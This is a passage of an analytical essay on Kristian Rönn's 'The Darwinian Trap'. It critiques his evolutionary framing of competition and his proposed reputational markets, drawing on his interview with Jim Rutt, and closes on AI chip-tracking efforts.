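Here *N*ᵢ is the number of individuals of species *i*, *r*ᵢ is how fast it can grow, *K*ᵢ is how many the environment can support, and *α*ᵢⱼ measures how much each member of species *j* slows the growth of species *i*. Growth slows as the environment fills up. If a catastrophe removes most of the competitors, the survivors multiply again.

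The equations support this argument less than Rönn suggested. In them, a species whose number reaches zero stays at zero, so they describe recovery only if something survives. With three or more species, the populations may also keep cycling without settling. The argument depends mostly on diversity, so the hypothesis is more plausible for early life, confined to a few places on the ocean floor, than for life today.

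Three months later, Rutt described nature as "metastable", meaning it generally keeps going despite occasional collapses, and Rönn said he wasn't so sure. The simple simulations that first worried him can't settle the matter because they left out the diversity that the counterargument depends on. Rönn told Seb that the best tests would be detailed evolutionary simulations and a search for life elsewhere in the solar system.

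### Instincts or institutions?

Readers of *The Darwinian Trap* often combine two different claims. The first is that evolution left humans with short-sighted impulses. Penguin Random House describes the book this way, saying that humans are "intrinsically wired" to seek short-term success and that Rönn calls these impulses Darwinian demons. The second is that competition rewards short-sighted companies and states, whatever their members are like. Rönn defines a demon as a selection pressure, which supports only the second claim.

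Rönn shares the blame for the confusion with his publisher. In the first post, he writes that "our innate tendencies often favor short-term gains", and treats this as part of the reason countries fail to cooperate. But most of his examples don't depend on an innate preference for short-term gains. Even a perfectly patient chief executive, for example, could lose investors to a more ruthless rival.

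The difference matters for Andrea Wenger's objection on Goodreads. She blames capitalism and colonialism for short-term thinking, citing Indigenous groups that often plan for the long term. This is a good argument against a strong version of the instinct claim, because if people were simply wired for the short term, whole societies should not be able to plan for generations. It doesn't rule out a weaker version, in which the impulse exists and good institutions restrain it.

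Her examples are weaker evidence against the competition claim, because colonial conquest fits Rönn's account of how ruthless societies displace more restrained ones. Wenger could still reply that Rönn makes a particular history sound like a law of nature. A general theory of competition doesn't explain why colonial empires arose when they did, or why some societies managed their resources well for so long.

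Infinite scroll is a useful test of whether evolution adds anything to the claim about competition. Ordinary game theory already explains why platforms adopt the feature, just as it explains overfishing, and the explanation doesn't require anything to reproduce or die.

Selection adds an account of how the change happens over time. In evolutionary game theory, a strategy spreads at a rate that depends on how much better it does than the average. With the fishing payoffs, the share *x* of platforms showing restraint changes at the rate −*x*(1 − *x*). The share takes about 4.6 units of time to fall from 99 per cent to half, and the same again to fall to 1 per cent. Restraint declines slowly at first and then quickly, but the outcome is the same one that ordinary game theory predicts.

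Explaining behaviour by selection is more informative when a game has several stable outcomes, because the starting point then determines which one prevails. It is also more informative when nobody understands the game. The economist Armen Alchian argued in 1950 that markets can favour profitable behaviour even if no firm knows how to maximise profit, since firms that happen to behave profitably survive and others imitate them. Infinite scroll is a poor example of this, because platforms can measure what keeps people scrolling and copy it deliberately.

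Rönn also fails to distinguish copying from replacement. His social media example is about companies copying each other, but his warning in the third post that those who refuse to play get outcompeted is about replacement. If companies mostly copy each other, a law against infinite scroll could work quickly, since the same companies would just switch it off. But if the more responsible companies have already gone out of business, somebody would have to build new ones. The posts give no figures to show which happened. For social media, then, evolution is a vivid way to describe the problem, but game theory explains most of it.

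### "Darwinian" or "Moloch"?

Rönn knew the terms "Moloch" and "multipolar trap" when he chose "Darwinian", which he thought was more descriptive. He said on The Jim Rutt Show that Liv Boeree had given a TED talk after he started writing, which made "Moloch" better known. If he were writing the book again, he would probably lean towards that name, because he saw no use in having too many terms for the same idea.

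Calling the problem "Moloch" instead of a Darwinian trap would have spared Rönn some criticism. The arguments about optimisation and analogy are both about biology, and a book on multipolar traps could have described the same arms races without provoking either argument. Readers might also have been less likely to think he was writing about instincts. But the name of a Canaanite god doesn't explain how such traps arise, and Rönn would still have needed biology for the Fragility of Life Hypothesis. A new name also wouldn't have answered the commenter who thought cooperators could win.

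## The Jim Rutt interview: would reputational markets work?

Few readers who doubted Rönn's remedy explained how it would fail, but Jim Rutt did. He had followed prediction markets since about 2003. In these markets, people bet on future events, and the prices show how likely they think those events are. Rutt also knew the economist Robin Hanson, an early champion of the idea. In *EP 277 Kristian Rönn on Darwinian Traps and How to Escape Them*, released on 20 December 2024, Rutt called reputational markets the book's biggest contribution and then went through their flaws.

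### How the market would work

In his third LessWrong post, Rönn starts from the biologist Martin Nowak's five ways cooperation can evolve. He sets three aside because they work only at small scale: kin selection needs relatives, direct reciprocity needs two parties who deal with each other, and network reciprocity needs a close-knit group. That leaves multilevel selection, which for human societies he equates with central authority, and indirect reciprocity, in which people help those known to have helped others. A reputational market is his attempt to make indirect reciprocity work across the world economy.

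The scoring method comes from Hanson's futarchy, a proposed form of government in which citizens vote on what they value and betting markets predict which policies would deliver it. In Rönn's version, participants answer a survey about what they value for its own sake and suggest ways to measure it. They then bet on how an organisation will affect those measures. The organisation's score combines the resulting forecasts, weighted by the survey answers. Anyone who does business with a low-scoring organisation also loses points, which gives suppliers and investors a reason to stop dealing with it.

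Rönn illustrates the arithmetic with an imaginary company, BigOil Inc. Suppose the bets imply that in 2025 it will emit the equivalent of 0.3 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, and that its pollution will cost people 1,053 years of healthy life. He gives each million tonnes a weight of 0.05 and each thousand years a weight of 0.1, so the score is

0.3 × 0.05 + 1.053 × 0.1 = 0.015 + 0.1053 = 0.1203.

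The units cancel, so the score has no units. Rönn invented the weights for the example, but any weights imply a moral judgement. With his weights, a million tonnes of emissions counts as much as 500 years of healthy life, and lost health makes up seven-eighths of the score.

In the example, a higher score means more harm, whereas elsewhere in the post a low score is the bad one. Reversing the sign would fix this. A harder problem is that the sum measures total harm, so a big company scores worse than a small one that behaves just as badly. If BigOil split into ten equal companies, each would have a tenth of the original score, even if their combined emissions stayed the same. Rönn would need to compare harm with output, or count the good a company does, which he says the score should reflect but the example leaves out.

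The forecast also depends heavily on an unlikely outcome. Rönn supposes a 5 per cent chance that emissions will exceed 5 million tonnes, which contributes at least 0.25 million tonnes to the average of 0.3 million. If traders had put the chance at 3 per cent, the forecast would have been about a third lower. Small pricing errors would matter even more for AI companies, where the greatest harms are improbable disasters.

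### Pressure along the supply chain

A score only has an effect if somebody acts on it. Rönn relies on the fact that hardly anyone can produce anything alone. He cites the YouTuber Andy George, who spent six months and $1,500 making a chicken sandwich from scratch. Advanced AI depends on chips that only a few companies can make. Rönn calls a supplier, investor or skilled worker a "governance node" if their refusal to cooperate can stop a dangerous project.

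In his main example, traders think that a company called Irresponsible AI Inc. is likely to enable a terrorist attack within a year, and its score drops. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most advanced AI chips, now has a reason to stop supplying it, because TSMC's own score will fall if it continues. ASML, the Dutch company whose lithography machines TSMC needs, could then lose the support of pension funds if it keeps dealing with TSMC. ASML therefore presses TSMC to drop the AI company, which has to change its behavior or lose to rivals that can still buy chips.

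Rönn's precedent for reputational markets is the pressure that companies with climate targets put on their suppliers. He says that Normative's clients have invited an average of 19 suppliers each to its Carbon Network since it launched in late 2023. This is some evidence that customers can influence suppliers, but it doesn't show that the suppliers cut their emissions. Inviting a supplier also costs a company much less than turning away a paying customer, which is what he asks of TSMC.

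### Better than ESG ratings?

Commercial firms already sell investors ESG ratings, which grade a company's environmental, social and governance record. Rönn reports that the average correlation between providers' ratings of the same companies is only 54 per cent, and that some pairs agree far less. Credit ratings from the main agencies, by contrast, correlate at 94 to 96 per cent. He blames arbitrary and opaque weights. Sustainalytics, for example, might give greenhouse gas emissions 24 times as much weight as Refinitiv does (0.048 against 0.002). He also complains that the ratings reward policies and promises more than results, so that Tesla has scored lower than Shell.

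A market could do better at judging results, because traders betting on BigOil's actual emissions have no incentive to reward the company merely for having an environmental policy. Rönn's point about weights is weaker. Two raters can disagree because they measure pollution differently or because they give it different weights, and betting helps only with the measurement. A survey would make the weights more transparent, but two markets with different participants could still disagree as much as Refinitiv and Sustainalytics do.

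### Can anyone settle the bets?

Every bet has to be resolved, meaning that someone decides whether the predicted event happened. On The Jim Rutt Show, Rönn suggested betting on whether OpenAI's next model would help terrorists carry out a major attack. Rutt asked how anyone would prove it. People would have to agree on what counts as a major attack, and the attackers might have relied mostly on another company's model. Rönn replied that police could seize a computer and find chat logs in which the model explained how to make a bomb. He accepted that proving causation is difficult in all prediction markets and said best practice would have to develop over time.

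His reply is only partly convincing. A chat log shows that the attackers used the model, but not that they would have failed without it. Traders could instead bet on something easier to check, such as whether an official investigation will blame the model. But they would then be predicting what investigators find and publish, so a company that kept few records would look safer than it was. No best practice will help with the worst risks in the book, because nobody can collect winnings after human extinction.

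Another problem with Rönn's design is that a warning becomes false if people act on it. Suppose an AI company has a 20 per cent chance of enabling an attack if it keeps its chip supply and a 2 per cent chance if it loses it, and suppliers drop any company whose risk traders price above 10 per cent. If traders price the risk at 20 per cent, suppliers drop the company, the risk falls to 2 per cent, and everyone who bet on an attack has overpaid. If traders expect this and price the risk at 2 per cent, suppliers keep supplying the company and the true risk is 20 per cent.

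One solution, taken from futarchy, is to make the bets conditional. Traders would bet on whether there would be an attack if the company kept its chips, and would get their money back if the company lost the chips. Rönn's sample questions have no such condition, but he could add one.

Santa Clara University's *When the Future Becomes a Trade* describes a similar feedback effect in the 2024 American election, when market odds influenced donors. It also objects that contracts on wars and health crises let people profit from large-scale harm. It argues that such contracts encourage detachment and erode trust, though not that they cause disasters. The objection applies strongly to a reputational market, which would need many such bets. An employee of an AI company, for instance, could make money from an accident they might have prevented.

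### Companies that keep quiet

Rutt also worried that companies may withhold the data needed to settle a bet. Outsiders can probably work out how much oil BP sells, because the oil market is fairly transparent, but other questions depend on information that only the company has. Rönn proposed that participants identify the disclosures that would most change their predictions. If a company refused to make them, its score would fall further as the resolution date approached.

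Rutt then improvised a second bet, on whether BP would publish enough to settle the first. If it didn't, people would get their money back on the first bet, but the odds on disclosure could still count towards BP's score. Rönn liked this and said the book contains similar side bets, including some on who supplies a company.

This is the strongest of Rönn's replies to Rutt, but it works only if the penalty for secrecy is large enough. If BigOil knows it will emit 2 million tonnes while traders expect 0.3 million, disclosing this would add 1.7 × 0.05 = 0.085 to its harm score, so it would do better to stay silent if the penalty were smaller than that. Traders might take silence as a sign of bad news, which would make secrecy less attractive. But if bets on secretive companies are often void, few people will research those companies.

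Low trading volume is already a weakness of prediction markets. Macey and Enriques (2026) argue in *Different Markets* that these markets benefit society mainly through the information in their prices. They add that limited liquidity has so far led people to manage risk with options and futures instead. Rönn's proposal would need separate bets for each organisation and each kind of harm, and many would attract few traders. A company could then cheaply improve its score by betting on its own good behaviour.

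### Whose values count?

Rutt suspected that the single score might be a bigger problem than the individual bets. He asked how to compare a company's sale of face recognition software to China with a 1 in 100 chance each year that it creates an AI that destroys the world, a comparison no bet can settle. Rönn pointed to health economics, where researchers ask people how many years of full health they would give up to cure, say, blindness, and turn the answers into weights. Market participants could likewise say which outcomes matter more to them.

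Rönn admitted that the answers would conflict and mentioned Arrow's impossibility theorem. The theorem proves that no rule for combining individual rankings of three or more options into a group ranking can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. Suppose three people rank their priorities as follows.

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Anna** | Emissions | Safety | Privacy |
| **Ben** | Safety | Privacy | Emissions |
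| **Carla** | Privacy | Emissions | Safety |

Two of the three rank emissions above safety, two rank safety above privacy, and two rank privacy above emissions, so majority voting gives the group no top priority.

The theorem does not rule out Rönn's plan, because it concerns rankings, and asking people how much of one thing they would trade for another provides more information than a ranking. Health economists produce usable weights this way. The survey's sample is a more serious problem. Rönn suggests that the results could represent humanity's collective values, but people who sign up to bet on companies are not a random sample of humanity.

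Even weights based on a representative survey might do little to discourage some of the harms Rönn most wants to prevent. He cites a survey by Spencer Greenberg's organisation, Clearer Thinking, in which only 19 per cent of more than 2,100 participants placed high importance on reducing global suffering.

Rönn also suggested having several competing markets. He thought it would be a sign of health if they converged on similar scores, much as bookmakers tend to agree on the odds for a football match. Rutt replied that bookmakers agree because of arbitrage, which means profiting from a difference in prices. If one bookmaker pays 2.1 times the stake on an Arsenal win and another pays 2.1 times on any other result, a gambler can put £100 on each and be sure to get back £210. Gamblers will keep doing this until the odds change.

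Nobody can do the same with scores. If a second market swapped the two weights in the BigOil example, its score would be 0.3 × 0.1 + 1.053 × 0.05, or about 0.083, instead of 0.120. Both markets would use the same facts about BigOil, and no bet could exploit the difference in scores.

Rönn conceded the point. He said that people can settle an argument about the height of the Eiffel Tower by measuring it, but that values have no obvious equivalent, so judgments about them would have to rely to some degree on the wisdom of crowds. That is a weak fallback, because crowds have mostly proved wise about questions with a checkable answer. The forecasts could still converge, though. Markets could publish the expected tonnes of carbon and years of healthy life lost, and let each investor decide how to weight them. Rönn's proposal would then lose its single score, and suppliers and investors would often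 disagree about which companies to shun.

### Who would act first?

Nvidia, which designs most AI chips, has little reason to care about OpenAI's score unless TSMC cares about Nvidia's, and TSMC has little reason to care unless ASML does. Rönn told Rutt that somebody in the chain has to care independently. Rutt suggested consumers, and Rönn added pension funds, which have a duty to people who will retire decades from now and so need the world to be in reasonable shape by then. In his post, Rönn says that pension funds in OECD countries manage $51 trillion, and that they are the main reason investors with 90 per cent of the world's managed assets have signed the United Nations' Principles for Responsible Investment. Rutt agreed that the chain could work if it included somebody who cared independently.

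The anchor would have to be strong enough to outweigh the profit from a dangerous customer. If that customer brings a chipmaker 30 per cent of its profit, dropping it pays only if partners worth more than that would otherwise leave. One partner is enough if it is irreplaceable, as ASML is for TSMC, but ASML would have to be willing to lose one of its biggest customers. Pension funds have limited power to make ASML take that risk. A fund that sells its ASML shares passes them to another investor and takes no money out of the company. Funds can do more by voting their shares or refusing to provide new capital.

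Asset managers also face pressure against climate commitments. In January 2025 BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, left the Net Zero Asset Managers initiative after legal inquiries from American officials, and the initiative suspended its activities days later. That September the Dutch pension fund PFZW withdrew a large mandate from BlackRock as part of a strategy that gave more weight to sustainability. Some pension funds behave as Rönn hopes, but the asset managers that invest their money may have stronger reasons not to.

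Rönn himself had identified this weakness in a plan Rutt proposed. Countries would let anyone inspect any site that isn't private, and they would cut off all trade with a country that refused. Rönn liked the idea, but he worried that states would take it less seriously over time to stay competitive. Companies that agree to shun profitable customers could also take their agreement less seriously for the same reason.

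### From reputation to chip tracking

Rönn writes that reputational markets are not "a silver bullet" and that the world needs both centralised and decentralised ways to promote cooperation. He has supported laws such as the European Union's AI Act, and he wants investment in other safeguards, including hardware locks on AI chips.

A brief search found no working reputational market, though one may exist under another name. Prediction markets sometimes touch on a company's reputation. Digitalis describes one on the betting site Kalshi, about whether Julie Felss Masino, chief executive of the restaurant chain Cracker Barrel, would still have her job on 1 January 2026, which drew more than 77,000 transactions in four months. People will evidently trade on a company's troubles, but this bet measured one executive's job security, not any harm the company did.

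Rönn's work has moved towards controlling chips directly. When he spoke to Greenberg on Clearer Thinking in September 2025, he mentioned reputational markets only briefly. He said every essential company in a supply chain has a kind of vote on whether a project goes ahead, but chipmakers can't use theirs well without knowing where their chips go and what buyers do with them.

Greenberg was more interested in another of Rönn's ideas, chips that can't be used to train an AI model without proof that it will be safe. He asked whether this was realistic when so many companies were already building general-purpose models. Rönn said it wasn't yet, partly because it is nearly impossible to know exactly what a large neural network will do. His company, Lucid Computing, was therefore concentrating on the easier problem of checking where chips are.

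*Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Lucid has 15 people and closed a $13 million funding round in November 2026, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Lucid Computing's $13M Bet* (2026). Lucid's checks cover only registered chips, so they cannot detect a secret cluster.

Chip suppliers have begun to act as governance nodes. Udinmwen (2026), in *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, reports that Nvidia is requiring cloud operators outside the United States to run verification software so that its chips don't end up in restricted countries. This supports Rönn's view that a few suppliers have great leverage, but Nvidia is responding to American export controls, not reputation scores.

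Rönn told Greenberg that such controls could be a first step towards global governance. He acknowledged that they wouldn't work on China, which is building its own chip industry because it has lost access to the most advanced foreign chips. Reputational sanctions could have the same effect, since a customer that suppliers refuse to serve has a strong reason to find or build a replacement.
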